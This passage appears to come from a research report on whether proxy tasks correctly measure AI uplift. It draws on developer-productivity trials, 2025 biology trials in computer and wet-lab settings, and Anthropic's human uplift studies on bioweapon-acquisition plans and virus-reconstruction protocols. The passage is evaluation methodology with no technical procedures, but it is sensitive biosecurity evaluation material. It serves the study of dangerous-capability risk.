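That is a null result; a reversal requires the plan to do some harm that the influence of skill conceals. Suppose an adequate plan lowers everyone's chance of success by a fifth, perhaps because people stick to written steps they should abandon. Without AI, people with adequate plans still succeed much more often (19.5% against 7.6%), since most of them are skilled. When AI gives everyone such a plan, overall success falls from 13.6% to 12.8%.

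This problem is likely to arise with AI in particular. A person without AI usually needs some understanding to write a good plan, so a high score is good evidence of their ability. A person with AI may need much less, which makes the same score weaker evidence.

### Help for people who cannot use it

The third cause is the hardest to see in an average. In this example, novices never succeed at the real task, however good their plan, because they lack the manual skill. Technicians succeed 50% of the time with an adequate plan and 10% with a poor one. AI helps the novices write plans but makes the technicians' plans slightly worse, because some technicians replace their own judgement with generic advice.

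| Group | Share of participants | Adequate plans, without AI → with AI | Real success, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 20% → 90% | 0% → 0% |
| Technicians | 40% | 80% → 70% | 42% → 38% |
| Everyone | 100% | 44% → 82% | 16.8% → 15.2% |

Giving everyone an adequate plan instead of a poor one would raise overall success from 4% to 20%. AI affects success only through the plan, so there is no bypass. Yet the proxy shows a gain of 38 points while real success falls, because the gain goes to people who can't use it. If AI had left the technicians' plans at 80%, real success would not have changed.

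AI can't reduce success at the real task if, for every person, it never worsens their proxy performance, better proxy performance never lowers their chance of succeeding at the real task, and AI does no harm by any other route. Even then, the true uplift could be zero. For it to be positive, AI has to improve the proxy performance of at least some people whose success depends on that performance, or help people succeed in another way.

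### Cases in which people used AI

Few researchers have measured both a proxy and the real task in the same people. The best-documented reversal comes from software development. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers working on large, mature software projects that they had known for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet models.

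Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. After the trial they still thought AI had cut their time by 20%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. These estimates all had the wrong sign, although they were human judgements and not results from a proxy task. The developers' forecasts still correlated with actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. The developers could tell roughly which tasks would take longer but were wrong about the direction of AI's effect, so an evaluator who checked the forecasts only by correlation would have trusted them.

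The same trial also came closer to a surrogate paradox. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected length of the task, when they could use AI. Earlier studies had measured productivity by counting lines of code, saved changes or submitted changes, and had found gains of 14–51%. By such measures AI helped in this trial too, even though the work took longer. The reversal is clear for time spent but not for the value of the finished work, because the extra lines may have included useful features and developers disagreed about whether AI had widened the scope of their tasks.

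Screen recordings suggest how AI could speed up one part of the job but slow down the whole. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. An evaluator who timed only how long developers spent writing code would have missed the time they spent checking it. That time affects the whole job but not the proxy, just as lost practice affects the real task but not the written plan.

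It is less clear that a proxy task would have given the wrong sign. Becker and colleagues cite two trials in which AI made people 56% and 21% faster on artificial coding tasks. In the first, people wrote a very basic web server, the kind of self-contained job that probably appeared often in the models' training data. But these trials also used different participants and AI tools, so the artificial tasks may not fully explain the difference in results. Becker and colleagues found evidence that three factors missing from a short, self-contained exercise contributed to the slowdown: the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, and unwritten knowledge about them.

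The slowdown may not have lasted. METR, which ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both estimates suggest a benefit, but neither is statistically significant because both intervals include zero. The original trial's interval, from a 2% to a 39% increase, only just excluded zero.

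METR does not trust the newer figures much. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. The missing tasks are mostly ones on which people expected AI to help a lot, so the true benefit is probably larger than the estimate. METR thinks developers likely gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

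These updates make proxies harder to validate. Evidence about whether a proxy gets the direction of uplift right may be out of date within a year. The real-task trial needed to check it also becomes less reliable as people grow unwilling to work without AI.

Other evidence from METR suggests that a proxy can exaggerate uplift without reversing its direction. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for three differently worded questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected such a gap because people use AI for tasks that were previously not worth doing. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time even though the project hardly needs one. However, both measures are self-reported,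 and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

A method that takes less work gives still larger numbers. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 records of work that seven METR staff had done with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and comparing these estimates with the time the staff spent gave savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. Nobody did the tasks without AI, so the exercise can't show whether AI sped the work up or slowed it down. It also covers only tasks that people chose to do with Claude Code.

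Outside software, Buçinca and colleagues raised the problem early, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). Researchers often tested tools that explain an AI system's advice by asking people to predict what the system would recommend. Buçinca and colleagues found that results on this proxy did not predict results when people made actual decisions with the system's help. This finding does not show that a tool that helped on the proxy did harm in use.

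*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports that language models working alone were good at identifying the condition described in a medical scenario, but members of the public who consulted the same models did no better than a control group. The misleading proxy was the model's score when working alone, so the study is a strong reason not to infer uplift from question sets, but it has little bearing on proxy tasks that people attempt themselves.

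None of these cases involves a harmful task, and only Becker and colleagues measured a reversal. The cases are reason enough that evaluators have to check whether AI's effect on a proxy has the same direction as its effect on the real task, but they don't show how often the directions differ in dangerous-capability evaluations.

### Questions to ask before collecting data

VanderWeele also proposed three questions, one for each cause, to help researchers judge whether a surrogate might mislead them. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, which reports these questions, suggests that researchers can be more confident in a surrogate if the answer to each is "probably not". This is a subjective judgement, as the paper acknowledges. It is still worth making before a study, when evaluators can change the task. Adapted to AI uplift, with some additions for what a proxy task changes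 besides the outcome, the questions are:

1. Could AI affect success on the target in a way that the proxy doesn't measure? Evaluators can list what a person would still have to do after finishing the proxy, such as practising, noticing mistakes and recovering from them. For each step, they should ask whether AI would help or hinder.

2. Does doing well on the proxy cause success, or do skilled people simply do well at both? One test is to give some people a good plan, chosen at random and without AI, and see whether they do better on a safe version of the next step.

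3. Are the people whose scores improve the ones who could go on to complete the target? Evaluators should recruit enough people at each skill level to report them separately. In the example with novices and technicians, separate results would have revealed that AI made the technicians' plans worse. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, a framework that Meta uses to check proxy measurements, likewise warn that a proxy can pass for a whole population and fail for particular groups within it.

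4. Does AI change what a given score means? Darmon and colleagues point out that a proxy can be accurate on average and still mislead if its errors are related to who received the treatment. Graders who reward fluent writing would produce exactly this error, because people with AI write more fluently whether or not their plans would work. Hiding which group wrote a plan does not fully solve this, since the style remains visible, so graders should score the correctness of each critical step separately.

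5. Is the AI assistance in the study like the assistance people would have in reality? König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give an example from privacy research, in which training a model repeatedly on the same data stands in for the single pass of ordinary training. The substitute makes models look more vulnerable to privacy attacks than they are. In an uplift study, an hour with an unfamiliar model may be an equally poor substitute for months of use.

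6. Can access to AI change which tasks people attempt or finish? Becker and colleagues had developers define their tasks before chance decided whether they could use AI. That prevented AI from influencing the choice, but METR's later trial had trouble because people knew that they might have to work without it. One of its developers completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. Giving everyone the same fixed task avoids the first problem, though people may still drop out.

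7. Is there any reason to expect the relationship to hold for a newer model? König and colleagues cite evidence that shortcuts for estimating benchmark scores fail for the best-performing models. Those are the models that dangerous-capability evaluators most need to assess.

Sometimes it is right to reject every available proxy. Darmon and colleagues describe six applications at Meta in detail, and in two of them the teams rejected all the candidates because none was good enough.

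When the answers are mixed, evaluators can calculate how large an unmeasured harm would have to be to change the sign of the uplift, as with the 22% loss in the plan-writing example. They won't know the true success rates for a dangerous target, but they can use a plausible range. If lost practice or misplaced trust would have to cut success by more than half to change the sign, a positive proxy result is fairly good evidence that the model helps. If a cut of a tenth would be enough, evaluators need to measure that loss on a safe task before relying on the sign.

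## Text tasks and laboratory work compared: the 2025 biology trials

To check whether a proxy gets the sign of uplift right, an evaluator needs results from a task closer to the target. Two trials from 2025 allow a rough check in biology. One measured how much AI helps novices with biology problems at a computer, and the other measured how much it helps them do physical work in a laboratory. Participants in both could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. AI clearly helped with most of the computer tasks, but in the laboratory the sign of its effect depends on the outcome considered.

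### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks. Participants answered questions, planned procedures or wrote code, but did not handle samples. With AI, they could consult several companies' models and compare the answers. Without AI, they could use the internet with AI search features turned off.

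Ten of the 57 people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, worked through six sets of questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding task, and the researchers decided at random whether that person had AI.

| Task set | Time limit per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
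| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% without AI, 27.7% with it |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% without AI, 41.3% with it |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | Higher with AI (25.3%) |
| LAB-Bench | 1.5 hours | Higher with AI (42.2%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 hours | Higher with AI (27.8%) |
| World Class Biology | 6 hours | Higher with AI |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (three coding tasks) | 5 hours | First task: 16.7% without AI, 77.8% with it. Second: higher with AI. Third: nobody scored |
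| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% without AI, 53.4% with it |

Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate overall (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer, not the share of answers that are right. After statistical adjustment, that share rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an uplift ratio of about 3.5 and an uplift difference of about 12 percentage points.

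In the first two rows of the table, which uplift is larger depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. On the virology test, AI multiplied the score by 5.4, a gain of 23 points. On the human pathogen test, it multiplied the score by 4.0, a gain of 31 points.

Long-Form Virology was the only set on which people with AI did not do better. It is also the set most similar to the laboratory trial, because both concern viral reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its genetic sequence. The 4.8-point gap was small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI made little difference because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. They also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, so they had to score one part of the task on seven criteria instead of ten. That makes it harder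 to compare the participants with models working alone, but it affected people with and without AI alike, so it doesn't obviously explain the missing uplift.

Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. For example, the models scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test and the assisted novices 25.3%, while on LAB-Bench they scored 60.5% and 42.2%. Their scores on the human pathogen test were nearly equal. Assisted novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model alone. The models' solo scores would therefore have been a poor predictor of how well people did with their help, although both sets of scores suggest that the models are useful.

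On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, assisted novices also beat experts who had only the internet. On the virology test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to an hour and a half, so the result doesn't show that AI makes a novice as good as an expert given the same time.

The trial's main weakness is that six of the eight task sets depend on the same ten people. Alternating between conditions helps, because each person is compared partly with themselves, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Even so, the gains are large and appear on nearly every set, so it is reasonable to conclude that AI helped these people with this kind of task.

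### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial held in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio helped to fund it. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

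The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring out small volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core of the workflow. The researchers used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate, so that nobody carried out a complete procedure for making a dangerous one.

Participants knew the goal of each task but had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Staff gave safety training but no technical help. Participants could attempt each task as many times as they liked, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

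Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as the primary outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

The test was one-sided, designed to detect a benefit from AI, so it could not have shown that AI made people perform worse. The confidence interval, which runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, is more useful for judging the direction of the effect. Only nine people finished, and if AI had no effect, four or fewer of them would be in the AI group about half the time. If one more person with AI had succeeded and one fewer without it, the estimated effect would have been positive.

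### How the choice of outcome changes the sign

The AI group did worse on the primary outcome but better on four of the five separate tasks.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Uplift difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
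| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Every interval includes zero. The evidence is strongest for cell culture, where people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI completed cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. However, Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, and analysing only the people who stayed can introduce bias if AI affected who left.

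AI users were ahead on two of the three core tasks but behind on the three together, because the combined measure required the same person to complete all of them. Fourteen people with AI succeeded at virus production, but only four of them also completed the other core tasks. Without AI, nine succeeded at virus production, and five of them completed the rest. An evaluator who tested only cell culture and virus production, and assumed that help with the parts meant help with the whole, would have wrongly predicted that AI users would be ahead on all three together.

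The results favor AI more when measured by progress through the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the share of people who reached a step was higher in the AI group for all but the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts as having reached the earlier ones. If AI helps more people start a task, that early lead can persist through many steps even if AI gives no further help. A statistical model of how far each person got gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped.

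The researchers had also registered a milestone for each task to mark partial success. For cell culture and RNA quantification, the AI group did better on both the milestone and the finished task. For cloning, a larger share of the AI group reached the milestone (28.6% against 23.7%), but a smaller share finished. For virus production, a slightly smaller share reached the milestone (13.0% against 13.2%), but a larger share finished. The milestone therefore gave the wrong direction for AI's effect on completion in two of the four tasks. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they show how easily the direction can change even when the proxy and the outcome are measured on the same people in the same laboratory.

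Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so a clear result on one task influences the estimates for the others. It also allows for differences in participants' skill. For the three core tasks, it gave an uplift ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8% probability that AI helped. For a hypothetical new task of the same kind, the ratio was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it exceeded 1.

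The 85.5% probability leaves about one chance in seven that AI would make no difference or do harm on such a task. It also assumes that the tasks are similar. Cloning was the only task on which people with AI did worse, and a model that combines tasks pulls that result towards the better ones. If AI was really less useful for cloning than for cell culture, the average over the tasks could be positive even if AI helped no one through the whole workflow. The researchers had fixed the primary outcome in advance, but they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

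The most relevant outcome depends on the threat. If someone must complete every stage alone to cause harm, it is the primary outcome, though that is also the least precise. If a group could share the work, or if someone needed help with only one stage, the separate tasks would be more informative. The steps are useful mainly for finding where people get stuck. An evaluator should choose among these before seeing the data, because people arguing for and against AI uplift could each find a result in these trials to support their view.

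### What the trials reveal about sign agreement

AI gave clear positive uplift on the computer tasks, while the primary laboratory outcome was slightly negative. That laboratory result is compatible with AI helping, hindering or having no effect. The trials therefore do not show that text tasks predict the wrong sign, and it would be a mistake to report them as a real case of the surrogate paradox.

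The trials also do not establish that text tasks and laboratory work agree on the direction of AI's effect. The combined laboratory estimate makes agreement more likely than not, but it falls short of 95% confidence that AI helped in the laboratory.

There is better evidence that text tasks overstated the size of uplift. The combined analysis largely rules out a laboratory ratio above 2.62, whereas the computer tasks gave a ratio of about 3.5. The published laboratory interval ends at 2.62 and the computer-task interval starts at 2.63, but these endpoints are not directly comparable because the second is an odds ratio. If 5% of people succeed without AI, an odds ratio of 2.63 corresponds to an uplift ratio of 2.4, so the intervals overlap slightly.

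The comparison also changes when the tasks cover the same subject. Long-Form Virology and the core laboratory tasks both concern reverse genetics, and the AI group did slightly worse on both, though chance could explain the differences. Perhaps the results agree because a closely matched text task predicts laboratory results better than an average over many biology questions. The agreement could also be a coincidence, since the text task may have shown no uplift only because participants already had the key paper. One pair of null results isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

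### Why there is no conversion factor

The trials do not provide a reliable factor for converting text-task results into laboratory results, partly because they differed in ways that no factor can correct. The laboratory result is also uncertain. AI multiplied performance by an estimated 3.5 on text tasks and 1.42 in the laboratory, which would mean that text tasks overstate the ratio by a factor of about 2.5. Uncertainty about the laboratory result alone would allow any factor from 1.3 to 4.7.

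| | Computer trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices, of whom ten did most of the task sets | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Outcome | Correct answers or points for a written or coded solution | A physical sample that passed a test |
| Duration | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Up to 39 sessions over eight weeks |
| Model access | Several models, with safeguards | Models from three companies, without safety classifiers |
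| Selection into tasks | Researchers allocated long tasks, while the ten others chose from a list that balanced progress across sets | Participants chose what to attempt, but some tasks required earlier ones |

The participants also differed in their experience with AI. Some people in the computer trial had already worked on testing or prompting language models. In the laboratory trial, everyone received four hours of general training in using them. Part of the larger uplift on text tasks could therefore come from users being more skilled with AI.

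The outcomes also allow different amounts of improvement. Without AI, 55.3% of participants completed cell culture, so a perfect assistant could not have produced an uplift ratio above about 1.8. In the computer trial, accuracy without AI was about 5%, so a perfect assistant could have produced a ratio of about 20. A ratio measured on hard questions therefore can't be applied to a laboratory task that most people can complete without AI.

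A longer trial could reduce or increase uplift. Eight weeks and unlimited attempts give people without AI time to catch up, but also give people with AI time to learn what the models are good for. In the computer trial, scores with AI rose over time on most task sets while scores without it hardly changed, though the longest task lasted only 13 hours.

The trials also differed in their safeguards. The laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The computer trial left safeguards in place, but Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. That figure comes from a language model's reading of participants' written comments, so it may include people who had difficulty but didn't mention it. Safeguards can't explain the gap in uplift between the trials, because any reduction they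 caused would have been in the computer trial, where uplift was larger.

The results for individual laboratory tasks are hard to interpret because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. AI helped more people pass cell culture, so more people with AI could attempt virus production. Among those who had completed cell culture, about 26% of people with AI and 21% of people without it succeeded at virus production. That is a ratio of 1.2, compared with 1.5 among all participants. But this comparison is no longer randomized, since AI may have helped less able people pass cell culture. The trial can estimate the effect of AI access over the full eight weeks much better than its effect on any one task.

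### Why AI helped less in the laboratory than people expected

In a separate forecasting study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 12% of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it, an uplift of 15 points or a ratio of 2.25. The first forecast is compatible with the trial's result of five completions among 76 people without AI, but the second is too high to be compatible with four among 77 with AI. An uplift of 15 points also lies well outside the observed interval. The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help, although the trial's results don't show whether they were wrong about the direction of the effect.

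The researchers were even more optimistic, assuming completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4% when they calculated how many participants they needed. Much of the error came from cloning, where they assumed AI would raise success from 58.5% to 85.5%. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which limits its value as a reference result for testing proxies.

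Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the models' benchmark scores and their effect in the laboratory. One is that benchmarks overstate how much models help novices. Experts write the questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask, notice that an answer is wrong or think of a useful follow-up. Benchmarks also leave out manual skill. Here the researchers cite Ho and Berg's 2025 assessment, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, of whether companies' biological evaluations measure bioweapons risk. Participants' views fit this explanation, since both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI also became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

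The other explanation is that participants did not use the models effectively. Some barely used them, and 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, so encouraging participants to use it more might not have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that participants needed more prompting skill than their four hours of training gave them.

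The computer trial partly tests both explanations. Novices in that trial also did worse than models working alone, which suggests that they too underused the models, yet AI still improved their scores greatly. Poor use of AI therefore can't fully explain the small effect in the laboratory, unless laboratory work demands much more skill from the user. The first explanation, that testing a model alone leaves out the user, is also incomplete. It accounts for why a model's solo score might overstate its help to novices, but not for why AI helped novices much more in the computer trial than in the laboratory. That difference must come at least partly from the tasks or the participants.

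Another possibility is that the models gave bad advice about the laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues found that the models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture but frequently made mistakes about the sequences and materials for cloning. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. An evaluator would therefore have seen uplift there when measuring how soon people got started, but not when checking their choices.

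In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues support this explanation with SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge (skill acquired through practice that is hard to put into words) was not the only thing holding novices back. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

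Newer models with better advice could produce uplift in the laboratory, even if users were no more skilled, if bad advice was the main obstacle in the 2025 trials, but they would help much less if the obstacle was manual skill. The improvement in advice is a reason not to treat the 2025 results as reassurance about current systems, but it is not yet evidence of laboratory uplift. The accuracy of advice is also a proxy, and novices may still fail to follow correct instructions.

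### Other evidence from laboratories

In Romero-Severson and colleagues' small pilot at Los Alamos, novices did better with AI, an effect in the same direction as the cell culture result. Unlike Hong and colleagues' participants, they could turn to an expert when they got stuck. Both results are consistent with AI being most useful for well-documented, step-by-step procedures.

The two trials also show how hard it is to choose the right difficulty. The Los Alamos researchers said their task was too easy, while hardly anyone completed the core tasks in the larger trial, with or without AI. A larger pilot would help to avoid both problems. Recording progress as well as completion would also let researchers compare groups even if few people finish.

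Hands-on studies are expensive and uncommon. Apart from the Los Alamos pilot, Hong and colleagues cite work by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, and describe such studies as very small, short or both. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that working scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. That fits the difference between the two novice trials, although professional researchers have different needs from people who are learning to use a pipette.

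### The laboratory trial is also a proxy

The laboratory trial is also a proxy for deliberate misuse, so its result should not be treated as the truth against which to judge text tasks. As at Los Alamos, participants had equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. They did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and the cloning task was simpler than real cloning often is. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that their participants could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project by themselves.

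Some of these differences could make uplift smaller in the trial than in reality. AI might be especially useful for planning a project or finding suppliers, which participants did not have to do. The researchers also barred them from studying the techniques outside the sessions, while a real attacker could consult a model at any hour for months. Other differences could make uplift larger in the trial. An attacker who had to work in secret with poor equipment might fail because of problems that no advice would fix, in which case better advice would help less.

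The trial also covers only novices. Trained biologists might gain more from the same models because they would notice mistakes that a novice would follow, or less because they already know most of what the models can provide. Prior experience made no detectable difference to AI's effect on cell culture, but nearly all the participants had very little, so the result is almost no evidence about experts.

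The laboratory trial is still much closer to the target than a set of questions, and can serve as an anchor study for judging other proxies. But participants in both the laboratory and computer trials could switch freely between models from three companies, so the trials estimate the uplift from the whole collection of models. Researchers can't use them to check whether the model that helps most with text tasks also helps most in a laboratory.

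## Checking that the proxy ranks models in the right order

An evaluator needs separate results for at least two models, on both the proxy and the target, to check whether the proxy ranks models in the right order. The 2025 biology trials don't provide these. The closest substitute comes from Anthropic, which has given the same written tasks to people using successive Claude models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

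### Two written tasks

In the first task, groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4, according to the models' system card (the report Anthropic published with them).

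In the second task, PhD-level biologists wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus, again with or without a model's help. Anthropic reports the results in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Acquisition plan: uplift ratio | Virology protocol: uplift ratio | Virology protocol: score with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 | 1.32 | 40.3% |
| Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | – | – |
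| Opus 4 | 2.53 | 1.82 | 49.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | – | 1.97 | 66.8% |

These ratios match the rounded ones in Vaccaro and colleagues' table of past studies. Opus 4 helped more than Sonnet 3.7 on both tasks, so the order held, but the size of the gains differed between the tasks. Opus 4 raised scores by 153% on the first task and 82% on the second, while Sonnet 3.7 raised them by 53% and 32%.

This is weak evidence that the order of models carries over from one task to another. Only two models appear in both columns, so there is only one comparison, and a proxy that ranked models at random would get it right half the time. Vaccaro and colleagues also report that the first-task uplift was statistically significant for Opus 4 but not for either Sonnet model, so it isn't certain that the Sonnet models helped at all, or which of them helped more.

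Both tasks are also written proxies, so their agreement on the order of two models doesn't validate either as a predictor of real work. Deloitte graded the first task and designed the rubric for the second, so if its rubrics favour some quality that doesn't matter in practice, such as thorough-looking detail, both tasks could share the same error. Anthropic warns that writing a protocol "may correlate poorly to real-world execution".

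### How a new rubric or control group can change the order

Sonnet 3.7's ratio of 1.53 on the first task comes from an updated version of Deloitte's rubric. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the model's own earlier system card gave a ratio of 2.1. Comparing 2.1 with Sonnet 4's 1.70 would suggest that the newer model helped less, but under the updated rubric it helped slightly more. Uplift ratios from different system cards therefore can't be ranked reliably unless they were scored with the same rubric.

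Differences between control groups cause a similar problem. Participants and controls had four days in the Opus 4.5 virology trial but two in the Opus 4 trial. The controls scored higher in the Opus 4.5 trial, so Anthropic calculated each model's ratio using the controls from its own trial. Dividing the scores in the table by these ratios gives control scores of about 34% in the Opus 4.5 trial and 27% in the Opus 4 trial. If Anthropic had used the Opus 4 trial's controls for both, Opus 4.5's ratio would have been about 2.4 instead of 1.97.

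Using separate controls is better than ignoring the extra time, but it corrects fully for the difference only if more time multiplies everyone's score by the same factor, with or without AI. People with a model might use the extra days better because they can keep asking it to check their work, or they might gain less because they finish early. Opus 4.5's lead over Opus 4 in the ratio is small enough for either effect to matter.

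### The 2026 trials

The order became less consistent with later models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports that biologists using that model scored 52% on the virology protocol, compared with 61% for those using its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group also made more critical failures, which are errors serious enough to ruin the procedure. In April, Anthropic reported that people using a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, made fewer critical failures than either earlier group.

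The table below compares these results with the scores of the models working alone.

| Measure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI: critical failures out of 18 (lower is better) | 5.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Model alone: first long virology task | 0.845 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Model alone: second long virology task | 0.912 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Model alone: Virology Capabilities Test | 0.477 | 0.483 | 0.574 |
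| Model alone: creative biology questions | 0.524 | 0.603 | – |

The people who used the models judged Opus 4.6 to be worse than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 also scored lower on both long virology tasks, but it scored higher on the two question sets. An evaluator who relied on the question sets to decide whether Opus 4.6 needed a full human trial would have expected it to provide more uplift than Opus 4.5.

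It is not clear that Opus 4.6 helped less. The Opus 4.5 group had four days and the Opus 4.6 group three, although Anthropic later explained that everyone had 16 hours of working time. Each group had only ten people. The two groups also had separate controls, so their scores with AI don't show which model gave more uplift. The reported average score for the Opus 4.5 group also changed between cards, from 66.8% in the first to 61% in the second, a difference almost two-thirds as large as the gap between the two models.

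The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is cleaner. Both groups had three days, and Anthropic graded them alongside the same control group of six people, so ranking the models by average result also ranks them by uplift in this trial. But the best protocol in each group had two critical failures, so the models tie if the evaluator looks at the best result instead of the average. The best result may matter more if many people might attempt the target and one success would cause the harm.

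Other tasks did not distinguish between the models. In a creative biology trial, twenty biologists with PhDs wrote reports on novel workflows. Those with AI scored about twice as high as those without, but Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Ten biologists also used Mythos Preview to write plans for a novel biological threat, and the graders judged the results consistent with those of earlier models. This task may be unable to rank the models, or Mythos Preview may be better than earlier models at known procedures but no better at inventing new ones.

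### Do rankings carry over between benchmarks?

Researchers have much more data on models working alone. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. They measured how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.52. If there are no ties, two benchmarks therefore put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order on average, compared with 50% by chance.

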